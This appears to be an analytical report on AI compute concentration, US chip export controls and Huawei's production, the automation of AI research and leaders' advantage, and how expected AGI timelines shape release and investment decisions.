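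Outsiders can't check the billion-dollar forecast against individual runs, but developers' total spending is better known. OpenAI spent about $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, also a 2.4-fold increase. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026, about three times the 2025 figure. Roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving customers, and most of its research compute in 2024 went to experiments. A $1 billion training run would be 2% of its 2026 spending, so a newcomer could pay for a run that size and still fall far short of the research behind it.

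The industry's spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, according to Epoch AI. That is almost 1% of world output and takes most of the hyperscalers' operating profits. The hyperscalers' capital spending has been growing by about 70% a year, while the cost of the largest training run has grown by 140% a year. At that rate, the largest run would cost about $15 billion at the start of 2030, which several companies could perhaps afford. By late 2034 it would cost $1 trillion, about as much as the whole industry spends in 2026, so the trend will almost certainly slow before then.

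### When the leaders' share runs out

Leading developers have been increasing their compute faster than chipmakers have increased the world's supply. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of compute tripled in 2025. Growing sales help pay for this expansion. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

This can't continue indefinitely, because no group of companies can use more than all the chips in the world. Suppose the leaders begin with a share *s* of the world's compute. Each year their compute grows by a factor of *L* and the world's grows by a factor of *W*. Their share would reach 100% after

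*t* = ln(1/*s*) / ln(*L*/*W*) years.

Epoch AI gives an example in which two leaders start with a combined 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches around 80% within five. At those rates, it would reach 100% after 5.6 years.

The dates below apply the same formula to the December 2025 estimates, assuming that 16 million H100-equivalents were running. They are arithmetic, not forecasts.

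| Yearly growth of leaders and world | OpenAI and Anthropic (18% at the start) | All five developers (38% at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold and 3-fold | Late 2031 | Spring 2029 |
| 4-fold and 2.5-fold | Summer 2029 | Early 2028 |
| 3.5-fold and 3-fold | Start of 2037 | Spring 2032 |

The real limit would come sooner, because other users won't give up all their chips. If the leaders could get no more than 80%, the dates in the first row would come about nine months earlier. The second row may be more realistic than the first. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's yearly output to grow from 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to nearly 100 million in 2028, roughly doubling each year. If other chipmakers expand at a similar pace, the world's stock will soon grow less than threefold a year.

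Until they reach the limit, the leaders can pull away by taking a larger share of the supply. In the first row, the five developers' compute would grow 64-fold in three years. Everyone else's would grow only about fourfold, and their combined share would fall from 62% to 9%. Smaller developers, governments, universities and Chinese companies would all share that 9%. After the limit, the leaders' compute can grow only as fast as the world's, so a follower that keeps its share stops falling further behind.

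Competition for chips is already raising prices. By May 2026, renting a chip for an hour cost about 30% more than earlier in the year. The earlier formula for a follower's lag assumed that a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute each year. If rents instead rose by 30% a year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget would be three years behind rather than 1.7.

The leaders' share of compute would probably still be rising if transformative AI arrived in 2028, but would almost certainly have stopped rising by 2045. Followers wouldn't regain their lost share just because the leaders' share had stopped growing. If five developers held 80% of the world's compute in 2030, they could still hold 80% in 2045. The number of leaders might even fall in the meantime, because they compete with one another for the same chips. Epoch AI sees signs that OpenAI and Anthropic in particular are consolidating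 the market.

The leaders could keep quadrupling their compute after the limit only if the whole industry did so. Even with better chips, capital spending would have to more than double every year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would pass $4 trillion in 2029 and $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch considers such growth feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy. A slowdown wouldn't stop AI progress, since companies could still add chips and find better methods.

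### Chinese chip production

American newcomers mainly need money to get compute. Chinese developers also need a supplier, because US export controls keep Nvidia's best chips out of China. Huawei is the main domestic alternative. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 and compares each company's leading chip at the time.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
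| Total computing power (H100-equivalents) | 0.88 million | 23 million |
| Peak speed of one leading chip (4-bit operations per second) | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 13.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| Approximate price of that chip | $20,000 (assumed) | $40,000 |

Huawei's output is under 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the top of the uncertainty range. Its strongest chip does about half as many 8-bit operations per second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei compares better on memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can fetch data. If the assumed price is right, Huawei offers as much bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia.

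The Council on Foreign Relations had also predicted that Huawei's share would be 4% in 2026, falling to 2% in 2027. To be generous to Huawei, it assumed the company would make 800,000 chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate. Epoch's researchers now think Huawei did make about that many. Huawei's production has therefore grown faster than most outsiders expected, but Nvidia's has grown so quickly that Huawei's share is still tiny.

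Much of Huawei's production has relied on foreign parts. In particular, advanced AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed next to the processor. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million stacks before the US restricted sales in December 2024, and Epoch's researchers expect that stock to run out in 2026. They estimate that the memory for Huawei's 2026 chips comes from these sources:

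| Memory | Huawei chips |
|---|---|
| Slower memory that Chinese companies can make | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The 240,000 figure may be too high. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* reported on 25 November that no Chinese company could yet produce HBM in volume. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was reportedly still making trial batches of one recent type. CXMT has the money to expand, having made a profit of about $20 billion in nine months. Its planned factories could double its capacity for ordinary memory. Processors are less of a bottleneck. SemiAnalysis calculates that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend processors a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them.

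Epoch's forecasts show how much depends on memory:

| Year and assumption | Huawei's output (H100-equivalents) | Compared with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | About 1 million | 1% |
| 2028, plus ten times as much smuggled HBM | About 11 million | 11% |
| 2030, optimistic growth in Chinese HBM | 12–18 million | 12–18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

More memory would not make the chips themselves competitive. SMIC prints transistors about half as densely as TSMC does for Nvidia, and Epoch's researchers doubt that China will have its own advanced lithography machines before 2030. Huawei plans to stack layers of circuits to make up for the lower density, but its first AI chip to use the technique should arrive in 2030, two years after Nvidia's equivalent. However, Huawei's Ascend 960DT will be available in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule, according to ServerNews' Russian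 article *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*.

Software has also been an obstacle. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but couldn't complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. The software may improve as more Chinese developers use it and report its faults. DeepSeek has since released tools that make Huawei's chips easier to use, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*.

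If China makes 12–18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, that output would be seven to ten times all the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Several Chinese developers could then work at the leading scale of 2025 on domestic chips alone. Matching the American frontier of the day would take longer. As an invented example, suppose Huawei makes 15 million H100-equivalents in 2030 and Nvidia makes 225 million. Huawei would then catch up in 2034 if its yearly growth factor were twice Nvidia's, or in 2042 if it were 1.25 times Nvidia's. Both dates are too late for a short timeline but early enough for AGI in 2045, which is consistent with Forethought's even odds between the two countries by then.

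### Export controls in late 2026

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Its policy has since changed direction several times. In April 2025 the government required licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules, but it lifted the restriction in July. In December, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the stronger H200 to China.

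A January 2026 rule let US officials approve sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China case by case. A seller could ship China no more than half of what it shipped to American customers, and the chips had to pass through the United States for testing and a 25% tariff (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*). In July, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reported that only a very small quantity had arrived. The first deliveries under Chinese import licences followed in August, but Chinese buyers had to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

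By November, around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. Each H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, so together they equaled about two-thirds of Huawei's output for the year. Beijing was therefore adding to the limits that American controls placed on China's compute, by keeping out chips that Washington had agreed to sell.

Chinese companies can also get access to banned chips by renting them in foreign data centres. On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule that limits sales to data centres planning to offer them such access. Large buyers must certify that they do not serve Chinese customers, according to UA.News' *Nvidia stops sales of advanced AI chips in China*. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* quotes Tencent's president, Martin Lau, as saying that the rule "sets everyone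 back in China". The next day Nvidia said that it had stopped shipping H200s and related chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter. It didn't explain why or say whether the decision was permanent.

The rule on renting could matter more than the end of H200 sales. Before the rule came out, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that the compute available to China would grow from 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 8.8 million by the end of 2027. Rented foreign capacity accounted for 2.8 million of the 2027 total, up from 1 million in 2026. The total would still grow to 7 million if rented capacity stayed at 1 million, and to 6 million if China lost all of it.

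Enforcement will also affect these totals. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's total. The range is wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Congress could also extend the controls to renting chips through the cloud. The House has passed a bill to do this, but an earlier version stalled in the Senate. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that treating a cloud service as an export raises difficult questions of definition.

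### Short-term and long-term effects of the controls

Supporters of the controls argue that they preserve an American lead during the years when it matters most. The Institute for Progress estimated that without exports or smuggling, the US would have 21 to 49 times as much of the compute produced in 2026 as China. In its later forecast, which counts smuggling, imports and rented chips, the US has about 16 times as much training compute as China. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2025) cites reports that leading Chinese developers struggle to improve their models or serve more users without better foreign chips.

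The controls have limited China's compute much more than they have held back its models, which are only about half a year behind on most measures. Distillation makes up for part of the shortage, and BOFIT's *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026) describes Chinese firms responding to the restrictions with their own innovations. A 16-fold advantage in compute might matter more if AI systems begin to do much of the research, since the side with more chips could run more of these systems.

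Critics argue that the controls hand the Chinese market to Huawei and so speed up the growth of a rival industry. Jensen Huang, who was Nvidia's chief executive until November, made this case for years. Some evidence supports him. Huawei overtook Nvidia as the largest source of new AI computing power in China after the restrictions on the H20 interrupted Nvidia's sales. Those restrictions also prompted Chinese officials to push companies towards domestic chips. Eric Xu of Huawei acknowledges that its chips are less powerful than imported ones but says customers can rely on getting Huawei's.

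In the short term, though, Huawei can't make enough chips to meet demand in China, as Xu also admits, so imported Nvidia chips mostly add to China's compute instead of replacing Huawei chips. That could change in the 2030s, when Chinese factories may be able to supply the whole market.

Critics of export controls also have a weaker case against restricting manufacturing equipment. Banning sales of finished chips gives Chinese factories more customers, but banning sales of lithography machines makes it harder for those factories to make chips. A government could loosen the first ban and keep the second.

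An invented example shows how the answer can depend on the timeline. Suppose that at the start of 2027 the US has 16 times as much compute as China with controls, or 6 times as much without them. With controls, Chinese industry has guaranteed customers, which helps it reduce that ratio by a factor of 1.3 a year. Without controls, the ratio falls by a factor of 1.1 a year.

| Start of year | American advantage with controls | American advantage without controls |
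|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 16-fold | 6-fold |
| 2029 | 9.5-fold | 5-fold |
| 2035 | 2-fold | 2.8-fold |

The two policies leave the US with the same advantage in late 2032. Controls give it a larger lead if AGI arrives before then and a smaller one if AGI arrives later. But if controls don't speed up Chinese industry at all, they give the US a larger lead at every date.

Nobody has measured that effect. The Institute for Progress expects Beijing to favour domestic chips whatever Washington does, and the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong support this. But Beijing may be cautious because of earlier controls. They showed that the US could cut off China's chips, so an offer to resume supplies gave China little reason to depend on Nvidia again. If so, lifting the controls now would give China more compute in 2028 without doing much to slow Huawei by 2045.

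## Scenarios and data on automated AI research and the leader's advantage

A developer with more chips than its rivals can run more experiments. Once AI systems can do research, it can also run more AI researchers. Some people expect this to turn a small lead into a decisive one. The first developer to automate its research would improve its models faster, the better models would do better research, and rivals a few months behind would never catch up. In that case, even if eight developers were near the frontier when automation began, only one might reach transformative AI in time for it to matter.

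### How a four-month lead grows

Suppose a leader automates its research four months before a follower does, and automation makes research five times as fast. In those four months, the leader does 4 × 5 = 20 months of work at the old pace. When the follower automates, it is therefore 20 months of old-pace work behind instead of four.

The follower then automates too. If its research also becomes five times as fast, it covers those 20 months of progress in four months, but the leader moves another 20 months ahead in that time. The lag is still four months, but the capability gap is five times as large as before automation, which at 15 index points a year means 25 points instead of five.

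The table shows some other possibilities one year after the leader automates AI research. Progress is in months at the pace before automation, counted from the point where the leader automated. The leader has made 60 months of progress in every row.

| What the follower does | Follower's progress | Gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never automates | 8 | 52 | 10.4 months |
| Automates in month 4 and becomes 3 times as fast | 24 | 36 | 7.2 months |
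| Automates in month 4 and becomes 5 times as fast | 40 | 20 | 4 months |
| Becomes 3 times as fast in month 4, then steals the leader's model and methods in month 6 | 48 | 12 | 2.4 months |
| Doubles its pace at once with tools the leader sells, then automates in month 2 and becomes 5 times as fast | 50 | 10 | 2 months |

If automating AI research speeds up progress, a follower that takes the same path as the leader four months later will stay four months behind, but the capability gap between them will widen. The time lag grows only if the follower progresses more slowly than the leader did at the same stage, most likely because it has fewer chips.

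The larger gap could still be decisive. Suppose that, after automation, a developer needs the equivalent of 20 months of progress at the old pace to be able to disable a rival's data centres. With a fivefold speed-up, the leader would have that ability four months after automating, and the follower would have it four months later. The outcome would then depend on what the leader could do, and was willing to do, in those four months. It would have less time against its closest rivals, since the lead among the top developers has typically lasted about seven weeks, which at the faster pace is worth eight months of progress at the old pace.

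### Software and chip production

One of Forethought's two reasons to expect faster acceleration on short timelines comes from its essay *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*. AI can speed up its own development through better software, better chip designs or more chip production. These feedback loops run at different speeds, and AI will probably automate the faster ones first. A company can adopt a better training method without building anything, but making more chips requires building factories. Forethought therefore expects the acceleration to come largely from software if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027.

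The other reason is that an obstacle that delays the automation of AI research can also slow progress afterwards. If each improvement in AI is difficult, expensive or time-consuming, AI research will take longer to automate, and further improvements will still be hard once it is automated. Forethought expects a later acceleration to depend more on chip production, which China may be able to expand faster than the United States.

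Acceleration through software favours a single developer, because that developer can use the chips it already has and keep its methods secret. Acceleration through chip production is harder for one developer to keep to itself, because manufacturers sell to several customers and rivals can see new factories being built. Acceleration through chip production would also be slower. If research became 1.5 times as fast, a four-month lead would be worth six months of progress at the old pace, compared with 20 months if research became five times as fast.

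But a long timeline doesn't guarantee slow acceleration. If regulation or a missing idea held AI research back until 2045, companies would keep accumulating chips for other uses. Once the obstacle disappeared, the first developer to automate its research could run far more AI researchers than anyone could in 2027, and the software loop might be faster than on a short timeline. Forethought's argument is strongest for timelines that are long because progress itself is hard.

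### Feedback that sustains itself

The example assumed that automation causes a single jump in speed. If better models keep making research faster, the leader's speed will keep rising. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a September 2026 paper led by Tom Cunningham of METR, calculates when this becomes self-sustaining, meaning that progress keeps accelerating even if the developer adds no staff or chips.

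Their main condition multiplies three quantities:

*k* = (return to research) × (gain in research productivity per index point) × (index points gained from better algorithms)

Acceleration sustains itself if *k* is greater than 1. Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. They take each unit increase in the natural logarithm of efficiency to add 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so algorithms that are ten times as efficient add 15 points. For *k* to exceed 1, each index point must then raise research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

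They estimate, from engineers' reports of how much AI helps, that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. That makes *k* about 0.6, so the feedback is not yet self-sustaining. They add that it has been getting stronger and could become self-sustaining soon.

Even below the threshold, feedback can magnify a lead. With *k* at 0.6, each improvement leads to another 0.6 times as large, then one 0.36 times as large, and so on. The total is 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 times the original improvement. Suppose a leader's extra staff and chips alone would make its algorithms 1.35 times as efficient as a follower's. If both developers have the same feedback, the leader's advantage becomes 1.35²·⁵, about 2.1 times. With *k* at 0.8, the advantage would be about 4.5 times.

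The estimate of *k* is very uncertain, partly because it relies on self-reports. Technical workers told METR that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview made its own staff roughly four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 15 index points is about 9% per point. A twofold gain over the same range would be under 5% per point, which would reduce *k* to 0.3.

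The return to research could also be higher or lower than 1. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of algorithmic progress of up to tenfold a year. At that rate, with the same growth in research effort, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. However, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If that means total research effort has been growing much faster than threefold a year, each unit of effort has achieved less and the threshold is higher than 15%.

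*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback from AI improving AI with the growing difficulty of research. Its model implies that a developer's progress could become self-amplifying before it visibly accelerates. Fast progress can also have other causes, such as more chips. Outsiders who watch only benchmark scores could therefore miss the start of a runaway lead, or think they see one when there isn't one.

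Acceleration can also run out. In one of Cunningham's examples, training requires two processes that each use compute, and AI improves only one of them. If each process starts out using half the compute, AI can at most halve the total. The leader then gets what Cunningham calls a "growth spurt", and followers can catch up once they have made the same improvement.

AI might also improve faster at the narrow tasks that make algorithms more efficient than at most other work. A leader could then be far ahead in algorithms but only modestly ahead in commercial or military applications.

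### What the laboratories measure

The most detailed public data on automated research come from Anthropic. In September 2026 it published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs, using a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the results for August were:

| Level | What the AI does | Share of work |
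|---|---|---|
| AL5 | Finds a problem, solves it and deploys the solution without a person | 0% |
| AL4, "leads" | Completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL3 or higher | Does at least large portions of a task under close direction | Over 90% |

In February, Claude had led less than 1% of the work. A jump this large may overstate the change in ability, because a modest improvement can move many tasks across the line between AL3 and AL4 at once.

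According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic built the index by drawing about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents and sorting them into 542 categories, some more detailed than others. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model rated the level of that contribution. The index may be accurate, but Anthropic's own product both did the work and graded it.

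The share of work that AI leads is also different from the speed-up. Suppose all tasks take equally long and must happen one after another. If Claude did its 26% instantly, research would be 1/0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. The fivefold speed-up in the earlier example would require AI to remove 80% of the total time. Human steps soon become the bottleneck, a principle known as Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that this has already happened at Anthropic, where human review has become the constraint as Claude writes more code.

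Direct estimates of Anthropic's acceleration are closer to twofold than fivefold. In September the company found no sustained twofold acceleration, while in October METR estimated that it was about twofold. These findings are compatible because METR's range was wide and progress may have sped up in between. The AI Futures Project derived a 1.7-fold speed-up from METR's assessment. At that rate, a four-month lead would equal about seven months of progress at the old pace, increasing the leader's capability advantage by three months.

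Naam's data on real tasks at OpenAI show slower progress than benchmarks do, which suggests that even this may be too high for research in general. Cunningham's distinction between narrow and broad abilities would explain how Naam and METR could both be right. AI might greatly speed up well-specified work, such as optimising code, but help less with choosing what to investigate.

Nearly all these data come from the laboratories themselves, and earlier evidence was thinner. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February risk report judged Claude Opus 4.6 mainly from a survey of 16 staff, because the model had reached the ceiling of most of the company's autonomy tests. Outsiders may soon be able to check more. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from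 several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own employees.

Anthropic's rivals don't publish the same index, which is the bigger gap. If OpenAI's models also led 26% of its research in August, Anthropic's figure would show how far automation had progressed but not that Anthropic had an advantage. Sarma and colleagues say competition and possible regulation may make laboratories reluctant to share such figures unilaterally. They suggest rethinking longer timelines if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. By Anthropic's index, that has already happened if AL3 counts as substantial automation, but it is a long way off if only AL4 does.

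### Scenario exercises

Scenario exercises let people work through what a lead would mean before there are data on it. In the game Intelligence Rising, players take the roles of governments and technology companies racing to develop transformative AI. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, draw lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. The basic rules are:

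1. Players form four teams, two for states (the US and China) and two for companies such as Alphabet and Tencent.
2. In each turn, which represents two years, a team chooses up to two policy actions and decides how to allocate its AI research. It can keep either secret.
3. All teams commit to their choices before seeing the others' choices. A facilitator then works out the results, sometimes with dice.
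4. Research moves teams up a technology tree with four levels, the last of which is transformative AI.

In the games, concentration came from competition for researchers, computing power and data. The designers originally based this concentration on talent, after noticing in 2019 that researchers wanted to work where the best researchers already were. Computing power became so important in later games that they gave it a separate rule. Governments often concentrated development further. Chinese players commonly nationalised their technology company, and American companies often joined a public-private partnership late in the game.

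Yet the games often ended with more than one team reaching transformative AI on the final turn, for example after a basic breakthrough had become public. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call this "winners take all rather than winner takes all".

That result is weak evidence against a decisive lead, because the rules make such a lead hard to see. With two-year turns, a developer four months ahead of its rival can easily finish on the same turn. The designers also chose to have a small number of developers. They had tried adding other kinds of teams, but those teams had little influence on the outcome unless they did advanced AI research or had authority over a company that did. The designers deliberately made AI progress faster than their own median estimates. The facilitators had helped design the game, decided the results of players' improvised actions, and wrote up the lessons themselves.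 They had completed report forms for only 17 of the 43 games.

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025, makes different assumptions and describes a more concentrated field. In its scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its American rivals and has one main Chinese competitor. AI assistants make OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50% faster in early 2026. By September 2027, the company makes about a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. The Chinese developer stays about two months behind, partly because China steals the weights of one of OpenBrain's models.

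At a year of progress per week, a two-month lead equals more than eight years of progress at the old pace. Almost any plausible lead would look decisive at that speed, so the scenario's outcome mostly follows from its assumption about acceleration. If AI made research only 1.7 times as fast, the same lead would equal about three and a half months of progress at the old pace.

In both exercises, the assumptions largely determine how many developers remain at the end. The exercises are more useful for finding moves that equations leave out. In quite a few games of Intelligence Rising, for instance, the side in second place attacked the leader to stop it from getting transformative AI. A visible lead could therefore provoke rivals to attack, a possibility that none of the models of leaders and followers includes.

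### How followers could keep up

Theft was among the most common events in the games. Players stole model weights or algorithmic secrets, often covertly, and some leaders found out near the end that they had lost their advantage. Theft was common partly because the game includes cyber power as a resource and gives players reasons to use it, so its frequency doesn't indicate how likely real theft is. But automation would make theft more valuable, because a follower could use a stolen AI researcher to help build its next model, and not just to serve customers as it could with a stolen chatbot. The thief would still need enough chips to run many copies.

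Employees who change jobs also carry methods to followers, but automation could weaken this channel. According to Mint, about 30,000 AI agents were working on research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August 2026. A departing employee might know the most important ideas but couldn't take the agents along or remember everything the agents had tried. More of the leader's advantage would then be in its model weights and internal records, so protecting it would depend more on computer security than on staff loyalty.

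Limited compute could slow the leader itself. Automated researchers need chips to run and more chips to test their ideas. If a laboratory has ten times as many ideas but can test no more of them than before, its progress may barely accelerate. Researchers have tried to measure how well extra research labour can substitute for experimental compute, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive. If labour is a poor substitute, a follower with plenty of chips, such as Google, could stay close to a leader that automated first. Smaller followers would be no better off, because they would have fewer automated researchers and run fewer experiments than the leader.

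Followers can also use the same tools as the leader. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accounted for 4.5% of all public code changes on GitHub in 2026, according to The Next Web, so much of the help that AI gives programmers is already available outside Anthropic. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic has imagined a future in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or more. A new laboratory would then no longer need to recruit hundreds of scarce researchers, one of the main obstacles to entry, but it would still have to pay for the chips that its AI researchers run on.

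This help lasts only while the leader sells its best research tools or someone releases open-weight models that are nearly as good. In the earlier example, a follower that doubled its pace with the leader's tools was two months behind after a year. A follower without those tools, but with the same fivefold speed-up after automating, was four months behind. If it also had fewer chips and became only three times as fast, it was more than seven months behind.

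## How expected timelines affect decisions on release, investment and pace

A few companies decide whether followers can use the leader's research tools or download strong models. Their executives' expectations about when transformative AI will arrive can therefore change the number of frontier developers, even if those expectations turn out to be wrong. A company that expects AGI in 2028 may keep its models private, spend more on chips or ask governments to slow all developers down. It usually also has commercial or security reasons to do these things, so it is hard to tell how much the timeline matters.

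### Publishing or withholding models

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that he thought openness was mostly good in the short term, because more people could use existing methods. In the long term, however, publishing code and research could leave several developers closely matched just as advanced AI arrives. A leader that took extra time for safety, or used a safety method that weakened its system, would then risk losing to a rival that did neither. He thought openness about safety techniques and goals, however, was plausibly good in both the short and long term.

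On this view, the same release can be harmless or dangerous depending on the timeline. A model published in 2026 will be long obsolete if AGI arrives in 2045, but it will help rivals near the end of the race if AGI arrives in 2028. A long timeline only postpones Bostrom's problem, though, since a developer that still publishes everything in 2044 will have close rivals in 2045.

Meta changed its policy on open releases while citing a short timeline to superintelligence. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defended the open Llama models largely on the commercial grounds that Meta didn't want to depend on a competitor's closed platform and didn't make its money by selling access to models. A year later he wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight", that it would raise new safety concerns, and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. In April 2026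 Meta launched Muse Spark and kept the weights private.

Commercial reasons could explain Meta's change just as well. Meta was paying heavily for researchers after Llama 4, and publishing their work would have helped competitors such as DeepSeek. Meta later released the weights of another model, Muse Glimmer, so Zuckerberg's expectation of superintelligence did not end its open releases.

Timelines explain less about the two best-known cases of restricted access. Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI limited the full hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* describes Mythos as the first model to raise serious national security concerns. A company that expected AGI in 2060 could have restricted both models because of such concerns. Restricting access also makes a model harder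 to distill, which benefits its owner whenever AGI arrives.

Governments can make release decisions too. According to Parekh's *'All Together Now' in AI* (2026), the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June 2026 and then restricted OpenAI's. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that in November Anthropic itself paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better.

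Chinese developers mostly publish their best models, and the reasons they give have little to do with timelines. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that keeping a model closed gives only a temporary advantage, while a company gives up little by publishing and earns respect that helps attract talent. He thought AGI could be two, five or ten years away, but he didn't offer that as a reason for openness. However, 80,000 Hours notes that it is very hard to make money from models that anyone can download for free.

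Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (November 2025) connects China's strategy to its expected AI timelines. It describes a "fast follow" plan in which China takes about ten years to catch up in chip production, accepts models that are one or two years behind while it does so, and tries to win by using AI in factories, robots and weapons. This plan is sensible for a country that doesn't expect superintelligence soon, but reckless if a two-year lead could be decisive. However, the essay is an American blogger's interpretation, and Liang's range of dates doesn't fit it well.

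If Chinese developers came to expect AGI within a few years, they might stop publishing their best models. That would hardly change the number of frontier developers, but it would cut off thousands of other organisations from the strongest open-weight models.

### Investment

An investor who expects AGI soon can justify spending far more on it. Suppose a laboratory has a 5% chance of building AGI first, being first would be worth $1 trillion on that date, and the investor discounts future money at 15% a year. At the end of 2026, that chance is worth

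0.05 × $1 trillion / 1.15³ ≈ $33 billion

if AGI arrives at the end of 2029, but only $3.5 billion if it arrives at the end of 2045. The date alone makes a ninefold difference.

On an earnings call in October 2025, Zuckerberg explained Meta's spending by saying that some people expected superintelligence within a few years and others in five to seven years or longer. He thought Meta should build capacity early enough for the most optimistic case, and that it could use the extra computing power in its existing business if superintelligence took longer.

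A start-up can't make the same bet as safely, because it has no advertising business that could use the spare chips. Belief in short timelines therefore favours companies that could absorb the losses if AGI takes longer than expected. It also makes entry harder for other companies, because those that build early compete with them for chips, electricity and researchers. This can keep newcomers out even if AGI is decades away.

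The same belief leads some people to start new companies. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with an announcement that superintelligence was "within reach". The company planned to build no other product before superintelligence, and by the following spring it had raised about $3 billion without a product. An investor who expected AGI in 2045 would have had little reason to fund a company that planned to have no revenue until then.

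Disagreement about timelines can also increase the number of developers. Yann LeCun's AMI Labs, for example, found investors willing to bet against large language models. If everyone had agreed that such models would produce AGI by 2029, those investors would more likely have funded OpenAI or Anthropic.

The economist Jason Furman doubts that being first will be worth as much as investors hope. In Harvard Gazette's *Who'll win AI race?* (2026), he says that the leading companies' valuations and capital spending suit a market in which one company takes most of the profit. Facebook could dominate social networking because people needed to be where their friends were, but a ChatGPT user loses nothing when a friend uses Claude, and can switch between the two fairly easily.

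Furman compares the laboratories to makers of ever-faster cars. Racing drivers care whether a car can reach 500 miles an hour, but most people don't. He thinks the best model will matter for cybersecurity, espionage and some research, while a growing number of other users can get by with a much weaker one. If he is right, investors are overpaying for a place at the frontier. They could respond by funding fewer frontier developers, or by funding the same number with smaller budgets. Smaller budgets would make entry easier.

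People who expect AGI soon may also have a financial interest in saying so. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic was preparing to list its shares, and that xAI had raised $20 billion, when their chief executives spoke in favour of slowing AI down. A warning that AI will soon be extremely powerful can also advertise the companies that build it. The warning may be sincere, but an investor should give it less weight than a forecast from someone with nothing to gain.

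### A single Western project

Short timelines have also led people to propose combining developers. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AGI by 2027 was plausible and predicted some form of government project by 2027 or 2028. If the US merged its developers, the eight organisations within ten points of the best model in August 2026 would become four: one American project and three Chinese companies.

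Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers the effects of merging Western AGI projects into one. Western developers would no longer race one another, but that might not help much, because regulation could restrain competing companies without a merger. Competition also sometimes improves safety, as when companies examine each other's models or publish safety research to look responsible.

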